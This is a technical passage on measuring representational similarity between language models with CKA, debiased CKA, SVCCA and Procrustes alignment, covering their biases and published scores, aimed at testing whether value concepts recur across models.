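Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity, usually the RBF kernel, $\exp(-\|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, where a small bandwidth $\sigma$ gives more weight to close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between examples and got similar results with linear CKA in most of their experiments. But a narrow kernel needs more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared vision models on repeated samples of 10,000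 images for linear CKA and 30,000 for a narrow RBF kernel, and the RBF scores still varied slightly more. Linear CKA is therefore the safer choice for a few hundred moral scenarios.

### Why the largest directions dominate

If Model B's question-or-statement coordinate has four times the variance of its topic coordinate, CKA with Model A falls from 0.71 to 0.24, even though both models still separate the topics perfectly.

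The general rule comes from writing each table in terms of its principal axes, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, next most, and so on. Let $\lambda_i$ be the first model's variance along its axis $i$, and $\mathbf{u}_i$ the texts' positions on that axis, scaled to length one. Let $\mu_j$ and $\mathbf{w}_j$ be the same for the second model. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

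An axis that both models share, with variance $\lambda$ in each, adds $\lambda^2$ to the CKA numerator. An axis with a tenth of that variance adds a hundredth as much, so two models can differ completely on a low-variance value concept with no noticeable effect on the score.

Kornblith and colleagues consider CKA's emphasis on high-variance directions an advantage. Image networks that they trained from different starting weights had similar leading principal components, and gradient descent tends to learn along high-variance directions first. In language models, however, a few uninteresting coordinates may hold much of the variance. In the previous section, one coordinate held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and another held 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. These two coordinates can largely determine the CKA between the models. If the remaining variance in each model is spread evenly over 30 other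 directions, and only the two outlier coordinates agree, CKA is about 0.92. If those two disagree and the other directions agree, CKA is below 0.05.

### High scores from unrelated activations

Standard CKA is biased upwards when there are few texts. Fill $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1, each with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. There is no correspondence to find, so one would hope for a score of about zero. But each of the $d^2$ entries of $\mathbf{Y}^\top\mathbf{X}$ is a sum of $n$ random products, and its square averages $n$, so the numerator averages $nd^2$. In $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}$, the $d$ diagonal entries have squares that average $n^2 + 2n$ for Gaussian numbers, and the $d(d-1)$ others have squares that average $n$. The denominator is therefore about $nd(n+d+1)$, and

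$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d+1)} = \frac{d}{n+d+1}$$

Two unrelated sets of random vectors with 4,096 coordinates have an expected CKA of 0.95 for 200 texts and still 0.29 for 10,000. The scores are this high because of the diagonals of the similarity tables, where each text is compared with itself. When there are many more coordinates than texts, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so both tables have large entries on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else, which makes them strongly correlated.

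Layer width also affects CKA scores. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. The expected score, by the approximation they quote for unequal widths, rises from about 0.07 at 10 columns to 0.71 at 250,000. Comparing one model with progressively larger ones could produce an apparent trend in the same way.

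Real activations are not spread evenly over thousands of dimensions, so their chance level is lower. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give it for any two tables. If one shuffles the second model's texts at random, its centered similarity table loses on average everything except its diagonal total, and the expected product with the first model's table is $\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{K})\,\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{L})/(n-1)$. Dividing by the sizes of the tables gives

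$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}$$

where $\mathrm{PR}$ is the participation ratio, the count of effective dimensions from the previous section. With 200 texts and 30 effective dimensions in each model, chance is about 0.15, and with 10 it is 0.05. Rescaling the coordinates to tame outliers usually increases the effective dimensions, and with them the chance level. So two layers with the same CKA may be at quite different heights above chance.

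*A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) reports a result that looks like this bias. It compared English sentences with their Italian translations inside DeepSeek-V3, using CKA, neighbour overlap and a third metric. All three peaked in the same central layers. But when it concatenated the activations of the last 20 tokens, only CKA was very high in the early layers. The concatenated vector is 20 times as wide as a single token's, so finite-sample bias is a plausible explanation, though not the only one.

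### The debiased estimator

Since the diagonal causes the inflation, the remedy is to leave it out. Set the diagonals of $\mathbf{K}$ and $\mathbf{L}$ to zero, call the results $\tilde{\mathbf{K}}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{L}}$, and replace the sum of products in the numerator with

$$H(\mathbf{K},\mathbf{L}) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde{\mathbf{K}}\tilde{\mathbf{L}}) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde{\mathbf{K}}\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde{\mathbf{L}}\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde{\mathbf{K}}\tilde{\mathbf{L}}\mathbf{1}\right]$$

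where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The first term compares the off-diagonal similarities, and the other two do the work of centering without bringing the bias back. The debiased score is $H(\mathbf{K},\mathbf{L})/\sqrt{H(\mathbf{K},\mathbf{K})\,H(\mathbf{L},\mathbf{L})}$. It can be slightly negative, which is a sign that it is working. Shi and colleagues prove that its average under random pairing is exactly zero, with a typical deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$. For 200 texts that is 0.007.

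Murphy and colleagues show how much debiasing can matter. They compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures, using 720 pictures for fMRI scans and 1,854 for magnetic recordings (MEG). Then they shuffled the brain data, pairing each picture with the response to some other picture. Standard CKA was only slightly higher for the true pairing than for the shuffled one in the fMRI data, and no higher in the MEG data. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and for random numbers, and it showed a small real correspondence only in the fMRI data.

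There is little reason to report the standard CKA score for a set of moral texts without the debiased score. However, debiasing does not remove similarity that is real but irrelevant, such as both models separating texts by length.

### Moved groups, outliers and stretched distances

Other failures remain however many texts are used. *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) found that one can sometimes change the score drastically, for example by shifting a subset of the points, with little effect on what the network does. Suppose a model spreads its variance evenly over 30 directions, one of which separates harmful from harmless texts. If the two groups are moved further apart along that direction, any threshold that separated them still does, but CKA between the original and altered activations falls from 1 towards $1/\sqrt{30}$, or about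 0.18, because that direction now outweighs the other 29. Safety tuning could plausibly do something like this to harmful requests, and a low CKA between a base model and its chat version would then exaggerate the change.

The opposite error, a CKA score that is too high, can occur when both models keep two groups far apart. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) give an example with two distant clusters in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*. Shuffling the points within one cluster destroys the detail there, yet CKA approaches 1 as the clusters move farther apart. Pooling requests, one-sentence scenarios and online posts in one comparison risks this error, because any two competent models will separate such different formats. This is another reason to score each source separately.

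A few extreme texts can also make a CKA comparison misleading. Soares and colleagues displaced only 2% of the points in a dataset, in random directions. As the displacement grew, CKA between the original and altered sets dropped to nearly zero, both for 1,000 synthetic points and for 10,000 activations from a vision model. They propose instead measuring the share of triplets for which both models agree on whether text A is closer to B or to C. This index is about 0.5 for unrelated models at any width and sample size, and it stayed near 0.94 in the synthetic test. Researchers who prefer CKA can at least remove the few texts with the largest activations and check whether the score stays about the same.

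CKA depends on the distances between texts as well as on the order of those distances. Suppose one model compresses the larger distances found in another but keeps all distances in the same order. Every text keeps the same nearest neighbours, so neighbour overlap is perfect, but Shi and colleagues show that CKA falls. They also show how training could produce such a difference. In a small mathematical model of contrastive learning, where a network learns which items belong together, two learners with different training objectives end up with the same order of distances but different distances. More data does not bring their CKA to 1. Several of the theoretical predictions failed on trained networks outside the theorems' assumptions, so this is a possible cause, not an established one. A low CKA with high neighbour overlap therefore needn't mean that two models group texts differently.

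### What language models score

Published CKA scores for pairs of language models range from about 0.05 to 0.9. None of the studies below was designed to study value concepts, so they are relevant to values only in showing how similar whole layers are.

The highest scores come from Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 instruction-tuned models from 8 families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They computed standard linear CKA at the last input token for the 91 pairs formed by 14 of these models. The average was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. They interpret this to mean that failing models fall back on similar, uninformative representations, while successful ones can reach an answer in different ways. The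 pattern was reversed in mathematics, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Similarity was also concentrated early in the network. It was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 after that point.

This apparent similarity may be finite-sample bias. With 200 texts and a width of 3,584, evenly spread random numbers would score 0.95. Usama and Chang also found that untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained models in the same comparison scored 0.612. They conclude that much of the convergence comes from architecture. Finite-sample bias could produce the same pattern if untrained models spread their variance over more directions, and a debiased rerun would help distinguish the two explanations. The score was 0.912 on the five problems that every model solved, but a high score is hard to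 avoid with five texts and thousands of coordinates.

Bias can't explain all of the similarity, though. Usama and Chang also counted shared nearest neighbours, five per problem, and found an overlap of 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones, where chance is about 0.025. So the models do arrange these problems similarly, and a second metric supports the difference between hard and easy, but the figure of 0.9 still shouldn't be taken at face value.

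Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared the Goldfish models, 125-million-parameter transformers trained separately on one language each. For each of 36 language pairs, they ran translations of the same sentences through the two models and computed CKA between the last layers. CKA averaged 0.78 for matched translations and 0.17 at chance level, which they measured by shuffling the sentences of one language. Related languages scored higher (0.82 for English and German) than distant ones (0.64 for Chinese and Arabic), and scores rose with the amount of training data.

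This result weakens one rival explanation for value concepts that match across models from different developers, which is that the models trained on the same web pages. The German and English models mostly trained on different pages, since Zhou and colleagues found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' corpora. The texts can still describe the same events and carry similar opinions, so shared subject matter could still explain the match. The models also share an architecture, but the shuffled comparison used the same one, and the alignment persisted in five larger models from different research groups.

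The score depended heavily on which activations were compared. The 0.78 came from averaging activations over all tokens in a sentence, with later tokens weighted more heavily. When Zhou and colleagues compared individual words with their translations, the same models scored 0.38, compared with 0.03 for shuffled words. Averaging probably removes much of what is specific to each language's wording and leaves the topic.

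Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied single concepts in 23 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They placed about 300 words in fixed sentences such as "Thinking of the following concept: w," so that only the word varied, and read the activation at that word. They also followed 40 concepts through 100 Wikipedia passages each. Using the debiased estimator and calibrating against shuffled data, they found similarities above 0.7 between models' concept spaces.

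They then measured how a word's activation shifts when the sentence directs attention to, say, the feelings the word evokes. They compared each model's shifts with those in Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model they tested. This similarity correlated at 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Its correlation with model size was only 0.31 and was not statistically significant. Better training data could explain both capability and similarity. One could reuse the design with moral vocabulary, since it holds the sentence constant and needs only a list of words.

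The lowest scores come from an informal study that a newcomer to the field posted on a forum in 2026. It compared six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, in four cross-family pairs and one pair of Llama models. The author ran 10,000 general texts through them and computed debiased CKA for every combination of nine depths in each model. Cross-family averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, and the best of the 81 combinations reached only about 0.2. The average for the two Llama models was 0.61. None of 500 random shufflings matched even the weak cross-family scores, so those scores were not due to chance.

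The forum study also included a test close to value concepts. The author fitted a linear map on general text and used it to carry a probe for toxic language from one model to another. Between the Llama models, the probe was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was right 64% of the time. This fits with low CKA going with poor transfer, but the comparison covers only one pair of each kind, all the models are small, and the study has not been formally reviewed.

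| Study | Texts and activations | Estimator | Similarity | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | About 200 problems per group, last input token | Standard | 0.83 to 0.90 | 0.86 between untrained models |
| Zhou and colleagues | Translated sentences, averaged over tokens | Standard | 0.78 | 0.17 when shuffled |
| Hu and colleagues | Words in fixed sentences and in Wikipedia passages | Debiased | Above 0.7 | Calibrated against shuffled data |
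| Forum study, across families | 10,000 general texts, all pairs of nine depths | Debiased | 0.05 to 0.11 | Zero by construction |
| Forum study, within Llama | The same | The same | 0.61 | Zero by construction |

Debiasing can't explain the whole spread in scores. Hu and colleagues debiased their scores and still got high ones, and the chance level accounts for only a small part of the 0.78 in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Averaging over mismatched depths lowers the forum study's means, but its best cross-family combinations also scored low. Model size is not a full explanation either, because the Goldfish models are much smaller than any in the forum study.

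The most likely remaining cause is the choice of texts and tokens. Fixed sentences, exam problems and translations limit how much inputs vary, and much of the variation that remains is in meaning, which both models are likely to represent. General web text also varies in format, language, punctuation and length, and models from different families may process these differently. The outlier coordinates may add to the disagreement. No one has yet tested this explanation directly by running these text sets through the same models with the same estimator. Until someone does, it remains possible that the same two models could have a CKA of 0.8 on moral scenarios and 0.1 on web text.

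## Comparing layers after a fitted alignment: SVCCA and Procrustes

CKA compares two models' activations without aligning them. SVCCA and Procrustes alignment first fit a transformation that brings the two sets of activations as close together as possible, then measure the fit. Procrustes alignment also yields an explicit map that can carry a concept vector from one model into the other. But a flexible enough transformation fits almost anything, so a good fit may come from that flexibility rather than from similarity between the models.

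### SVCCA in two steps

As before, $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ hold two models' activations for the same $n$ texts, with one row per text and every column centred. SVCCA first simplifies each matrix separately using the singular value decomposition, which writes $\mathbf{X}$ as $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{S}\mathbf{V}^\top$. The columns of $\mathbf{V}$ are the principal axes of the activations. Each column of $\mathbf{U}$ gives the texts' positions along one axis, scaled so that the column has length one. $\mathbf{S}$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, whose squares are proportional to the variance along each axis. The researcher keeps the axes with the largest singular values, just enough to explain a chosen share of the variance, such as 99%, and drops the rest.

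The second step is canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It finds a weighted sum of the first model's kept axes and a weighted sum of the second model's that correlate as strongly as possible across the texts. Then it finds the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and so on. Let $\mathbf{U}_X$ and $\mathbf{U}_Y$ hold the texts' positions on the $k_X$ and $k_Y$ kept axes. The weighted sums $\mathbf{U}_X\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{U}_Y\mathbf{b}$, with $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ of length one, have the correlation $\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{U}_X^\top\mathbf{U}_Y\mathbf{b}$. The largest value this can take is the largest singular value of $\mathbf{U}_X^\top\mathbf{U}_Y$, and the later pairs give the other singular values. These are the canonical correlations $\rho_i$, and the SVCCA score is usually their mean:

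$$\mathrm{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i = \frac{\|\mathbf{U}_X^\top\mathbf{U}_Y\|_*}{k}, \qquad k = \min(k_X, k_Y)$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a table's singular values.

Most linear distortions do not affect SVCCA because $\mathbf{S}$ does not appear in this formula. Stretching or shearing the activations changes how much variance each axis has, but the kept positions still span the same space, so $\mathbf{U}_X$ changes only by a rotation and the correlations stay the same. In the earlier example with four texts, Model A has one coordinate for the topic, and Model B has the same coordinate plus one for whether the text is a question or a statement. The topic coordinates correlate perfectly, so SVCCA is 1, and it stays 1 when the question coordinate has four times the variance, a change that lowered CKA from 0.71 to 0.24.

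A plain mean counts a pair of directions that carries most of the activations no more than a pair that carries almost nothing. Morcos and colleagues proposed projection-weighted CCA as a remedy, and Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, give its formula:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j|$$

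Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ holds the texts' positions on the first model's $i$-th canonical direction, scaled to length one, and $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the $j$-th column of $\mathbf{X}$. A direction gets a large weight if many of the model's coordinates vary with it. The weights come from the first model only, so swapping the models changes the score. They also depend on the coordinates used for $\mathbf{X}$, because a sum of absolute values changes under rotation. This is a drawback for the residual stream, where the choice of coordinates is largely arbitrary.

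### What the variance cutoff can delete

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) point out that SVCCA is invariant to linear maps only if its first step keeps the same subspace. Suppose Model B's question coordinate grows to 100 times the variance of its topic coordinate. The question coordinate then holds just over 99% of the variance, so a 99% cutoff keeps it and drops the topic coordinate. The SVCCA similarity with Model A falls from 1 to 0, although Model B still separates the topics perfectly.

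A value concept can disappear in the same way. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, a gap of $\delta$ between the two group averages contributes $\delta^2/4$ to the variance. If $r$ is the root-mean-square distance of the texts from the overall average, the total variance is $r^2$, so a gap of $r/5$ accounts for 1% of it. A 99% cutoff can therefore delete a direction along which the group averages differ by almost $r/5$, even if the two groups don't overlap along that direction.

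Outlier coordinates make this more likely, because they increase $r$ without widening the gap. In Qwen2.5-7B, where one coordinate held 59% of the variance, removing it would raise every other direction's share by a factor of about 2.4. A simple check is to train a probe for the concept on the kept axes alone. If it does worse than a probe on the full activations, the cutoff is too strict.

### Why few texts push the correlations towards 1

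Keeping more axes protects faint concepts but can also force perfect correlations between unrelated models. A centred column with $n$ entries lies in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. If $k_X + k_Y$ is larger than $n-1$, the two models' kept spaces must overlap in at least $k_X + k_Y - (n-1)$ dimensions, each of which gives a canonical correlation of exactly 1. With 200 texts and 150 axes per model, at least 101 of the 150 correlations are 1, even if one table contains random numbers. If either model keeps all 199 axes, the score is 1.

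The inflation is still serious with fewer axes. For unrelated tables, the expected mean of the squared correlations is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\rho_i^2\right] = \frac{\max(k_X,k_Y)}{n-1}$$

With 200 texts and 50 axes per model, the mean squared correlation expected by chance is 0.25. The mean correlation is about 0.44, and the best-matched pairs exceed 0.8. Reducing the mean square to 0.01 with 50 axes would take about 5,000 texts.

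This is the chance formula for CKA from the previous section in another form. Rescaling all the kept axes to equal variance makes the participation ratio equal to the number of axes, and CKA becomes $\sum_i\rho_i^2/\sqrt{k_Xk_Y}$. The number of kept axes is usually much larger than the participation ratio of the original activations, because low-variance axes count in full. SVCCA therefore tends to have a higher chance level than CKA on the same texts. With a few hundred moral scenarios, an SVCCA score is hard to interpret without the score for shuffled texts.

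### An unlearning study where SVCCA narrowed the gap

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of some training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Yong and colleagues asked whether the resulting models resemble models that never saw the data. In their main experiment, they used several unlearning methods to make an image classifier forget one class, then compared the results with classifiers retrained without that class. On images of the forgotten class, a held-out retrained classifier had an average CKA of 0.80 with the other retrained classifiers, while the unlearned models scored between 0.02 and 0.63.

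They then repeated the comparison with SVCCA. Scores were again high early in the network, with clearer differences near the end. In the last two layers, the retrained control scored lower than it had under CKA. This narrowed the gap between the control and the altered models, but it isn't evidence that the altered models had forgotten more than CKA suggested.

This is probably because SVCCA gives full weight to low-variance axes, which may differ greatly between training runs. Kornblith and colleagues, whom Yong and colleagues cite, likewise found CKA better at matching networks trained from different starting weights. The SVCCA comparison used image classifiers and a single retrained reference, so it is only suggestive for language models. Still, a low SVCCA score between Llama and Qwen doesn't necessarily mean that their representations differ much, because two models trained with the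 same recipe but different seeds might score just as low.

### Deriving the best rotation

Procrustes alignment is stricter, since it allows only rotations and reflections. It looks for the table $\mathbf{Q}$ with $\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{Q} = \mathbf{I}$ that makes $\mathbf{X}\mathbf{Q}$ as close as possible to $\mathbf{Y}$. A rotation leaves the size of $\mathbf{X}$ unchanged, so the misfit expands to

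$$\|\mathbf{X}\mathbf{Q}-\mathbf{Y}\|_F^2 = \|\mathbf{X}\|_F^2 + \|\mathbf{Y}\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{Y})$$

Only the last term depends on $\mathbf{Q}$, and the task is to make its trace as large as possible. Take the singular value decomposition of the cross-product table, $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{Y} = \mathbf{U}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^\top$ (a different $\mathbf{U}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ from those in SVCCA). The trace becomes $\mathrm{tr}(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{Z}) = \sum_i\sigma_i z_{ii}$, where $\mathbf{Z} = \mathbf{V}^\top\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{U}$ is also a rotation or reflection. None of its entries can exceed 1, so the best choice is $\mathbf{Z} = \mathbf{I}$, which gives

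$$\mathbf{Q} = \mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}^\top, \qquad d^2 = \|\mathbf{X}\|_F^2 + \|\mathbf{Y}\|_F^2 - 2\,\|\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{Y}\|_*$$

The quantity $d^2$ is the squared Procrustes distance, though some papers call it simply the distance. (Anyone copying the formula should check which way round the tables are. Ding and colleagues put neurons in rows, and for that layout the product inside the nuclear norm should be $\mathbf{X}\mathbf{Y}^\top$, not the $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{Y}$ that they print.)

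Dividing each table by its Frobenius norm removes the dependence on overall size and gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{\|\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{Y}\|_*}{\|\mathbf{X}\|_F\,\|\mathbf{Y}\|_F}, \qquad d^2 = 2 - 2s$$

The square of $s$ is easier to interpret because it is the share of one model's variance that the other model's activations explain after the best rotation and overall rescaling. A similarity of 0.7, for example, leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

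Procrustes similarity is also inflated when there are few texts. For two unrelated sets of 200 random vectors, one per text, with 4,096 coordinates each, $s$ is close to 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for standard CKA. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, half as many as an unrestricted linear map, so ruling out stretching does little to prevent overfitting.

### Models of different widths

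If one model has 3,584 coordinates and the other 4,096, the researcher can add 512 columns of zeros to the narrower table. The zeros don't change the nuclear norm, so the formulas for $d^2$ and $s$ still hold, and any variation in the wider model that the narrower one can't accommodate counts as misfit. A map from the narrower model to the wider one can preserve every length and angle, but a map in the other direction has to discard at least 512 dimensions.

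*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses the version without padding. It keeps only the directions with nonzero singular values. The map then acts as a rotation on the subspace that the two models' fitting data share and sends everything else to zero. The number of these directions can't exceed either model's width or the number of fitting examples minus one.

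A map fitted on only 300 texts covers at most 299 directions, so a random vector in 4,096 dimensions would keep only about 27% of its length when mapped. A fairness vector could fail to transfer simply because the fitting texts never varied in its direction. Before concluding that two models disagree, a researcher should check how much of the vector lies in the space the map covers.

### How much each direction counts

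If the two models share an axis with variance $\lambda$ in one and $\mu$ in the other, the axis contributes in proportion to $\sqrt{\lambda\mu}$ to the Procrustes numerator and $\lambda\mu$ to the CKA numerator. A shared axis with a tenth of another's variance in both models therefore counts a tenth as much in Procrustes similarity and a hundredth as much in CKA. SVCCA gives an axis full weight if it passes the cutoff and no weight otherwise.

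The examples from the previous section show how much the three scores can differ. The last two rows are the cases with outlier coordinates in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Case | SVCCA (99% cutoff) | Procrustes $s$ | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A and Model B, equal variances | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The same, question coordinate with four times the variance | 1 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Only the outlier coordinates agree | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
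| Everything except the outlier coordinates agrees | 0.97 | 0.53 | Under 0.05 |

Procrustes similarity is the least extreme of the three, and Ding and colleagues found that it did consistently well in their benchmarks. It still can't show whether a value concept recurs, because a direction with 1% of the variance in both models adds at most 0.01 to $s$, whether or not it separates harmful from harmless texts.

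### Why the fit must not include the concept

Since Procrustes alignment produces a map, it is tempting to fit the map on the concept vectors themselves and see how well they match. Such a test can't fail. Let the rows of $\mathbf{C}$ be $m$ concept vectors from the first model, and let the rows of $\mathbf{D}$ be the corresponding vectors from the second. If the rows of $\mathbf{C}$ are linearly independent, the map

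$$\mathbf{A} = \mathbf{C}^\top(\mathbf{C}\mathbf{C}^\top)^{-1}\mathbf{D}$$

gives $\mathbf{C}\mathbf{A} = \mathbf{D}$ exactly. As with too few texts, the match is perfect whatever $\mathbf{D}$ contains, even if the researcher swaps the labels of Care and Loyalty in the second model. Five moral foundations in a space of 4,096 dimensions are practically certain to be linearly independent.

Restricting the map to rotations and reflections doesn't help with a single concept. For any two different unit vectors $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{d}$, the reflection

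$$\mathbf{Q} = \mathbf{I} - 2\,\frac{(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{d})(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{d})^\top}{\|\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{d}\|^2}$$

sends $\mathbf{c}$ exactly to $\mathbf{d}$. It could turn one model's harmfulness direction into another model's direction for question marks. With several concepts, a rotation is more constrained, because it can match them all only if the angles among them are the same in both models. Checking those angles is a real test, but of how values relate to one another and not of what any one of them means.

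So the researcher has to fit the map on other material and freeze it before applying it to the concept vector, as in the transfer test described at the start. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so even a moderate cosine between the mapped vector and the receiving model's own concept vector is evidence of a match.

Keeping the concept out of the fit takes some care. Murphy and Brostow held out words that share no stem with any fitting word, so that a map fitted on "elephants" couldn't help with "elephant". For image classes, they also removed the test classes' neighbours in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. For harmfulness, the contrast set and close paraphrases of it clearly have to be removed. Removing every text about crime or injury is riskier, since the map may then not cover the directions in which the models represent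 harm. It seems sensible to fit the map with and without such texts and report both results.

Murphy and Brostow also compare each fitted rotation with three controls. A rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs has the same flexibility but no true correspondence to find. A random direction shows what any push of that size would do. The receiving model's own vector gives a realistic maximum.

### Rotations between seeds

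If two models trained the same way from different seeds differ mainly in their coordinate systems, a tool built for one should fail on the other until the other's activations are rotated to match. McCann (2026) tested this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, using sparse autoencoders on nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different seeds. A sparse autoencoder's encoder turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. The reconstruction score is 1 if the rebuilt activations are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always predicting the average activation.

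McCann trained an autoencoder on activations from the first seed and ran it on activations from the others. The mean score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across seven places in the residual stream, and it was negative everywhere from the third layer on. When McCann fitted a Procrustes rotation for each pair of seeds at each place and ran the same autoencoder on the rotated activations, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. A toy model with 104,000 parameters, trained to match brackets, showed the same result more clearly.

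The fitted rotations looked random. Their Frobenius distance from the identity matrix averaged 31.99, and the distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is about $\sqrt{2\cdot512} = 32.00$. Their eigenvalues also followed the distribution for random rotations. This supports the idea that each seed produces arbitrary coordinates. It is weaker evidence that the models represent the same things, because a rotation fitted between two unrelated tables could look just as random.

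The reconstruction scores have a similar weakness. In the toy model, McCann gave the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and it scored 0.94 to 0.98. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's forum post about the work, presents this as a sign of how badly the unrotated transfer fails. But it also means a high score only requires activations spread in the right directions. The rotation could restore reconstruction by lining up the main axes of variation, even if individual features responded to different texts.

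A more relevant measure for concepts is whether a feature responds to the same tokens in both models. The average correlation between a feature's strengths in the two Pythia models was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose to between 15% and 51%, depending on the layer. So the rotation recovers a substantial part of the match but leaves many features unmatched. McCann doesn't describe testing the rotation on a separate batch, but this is probably a minor problem because the Pythia sample had about 65,000 tokens for only 512 dimensions.

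When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each seed, the decoders' feature vectors matched without any rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with the other findings, because if the coordinates differ by a random rotation, the best match among thousands of vectors in 512 dimensions should be below 0.2. Perhaps the autoencoders all started from the same random weights and many of their vectors hardly changed, but this is a guess. Whatever the cause, comparing decoder vectors by cosine, which McCann describes as the usual test of whether features recur, did not detect a complete failure of the encoder.

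Coordinates can also drift within a single training run. An autoencoder from step 3,000 of one Pythia model scored −0.86 on activations from step 143,000, and 0.73 after the activations were aligned with a rotation. That rotation was about half as far from the identity as the rotations between seeds. The result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and the forum post calls it the most dubious part of the experiment. If it holds up, comparing checkpoints directly by cosine, as Reblitz-Richardson did with OLMo-3, is safer late in training than early.

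McCann's abstract also claims that rotation lets steering vectors transfer between seeds, but the paper's experiments use only unrotated vectors. The forum post lists transfer with rotation among its predictions, along with a replication at 10 billion parameters or more.

### Rotations between model families

Two seeds share their design and training data, so a rotation between them is the easiest case. Murphy and Brostow studied 23 base language models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They did most of their comparisons on vectors that describe a layer's influence on the output, not on activations. At layer $\ell$, a table $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ (the Jacobian) records how much each coordinate of the final layer's output changes when one nudges each coordinate at layer $\ell$, averaged over many texts. If $\mathbf{u}_t$ is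 the vector with which the model scores word $t$ at the output, then

$$\mathbf{v}_t = \mathbf{J}_\ell^\top\mathbf{u}_t$$

is the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Every word gets one such vector in every model, and Murphy and Brostow call the arrangement of these vectors the model's J-space.

Before fitting any alignment, the researchers computed debiased CKA on 1,456 words. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, CKA rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 for shuffled words. Part of this similarity comes from the output vectors, which scored 0.64 on their own. Resetting all the intermediate layers to random weights gave 0.57, so the trained layers also contribute to the similarity. When the researchers removed what they could predict from how often words occur together in a corpus,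 CKA fell only to 0.72. This makes shared word statistics a less likely explanation, although such counts are a crude summary of a training corpus.

They then fitted a Procrustes rotation on 6,000 words for each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. In late layers, $s$ averaged 0.77 on those words, so the rotation explained about 59% of the variance. Shuffled word pairs gave 0.40, or 16%, so the chance level of Procrustes similarity isn't close to zero even with thousands of examples.

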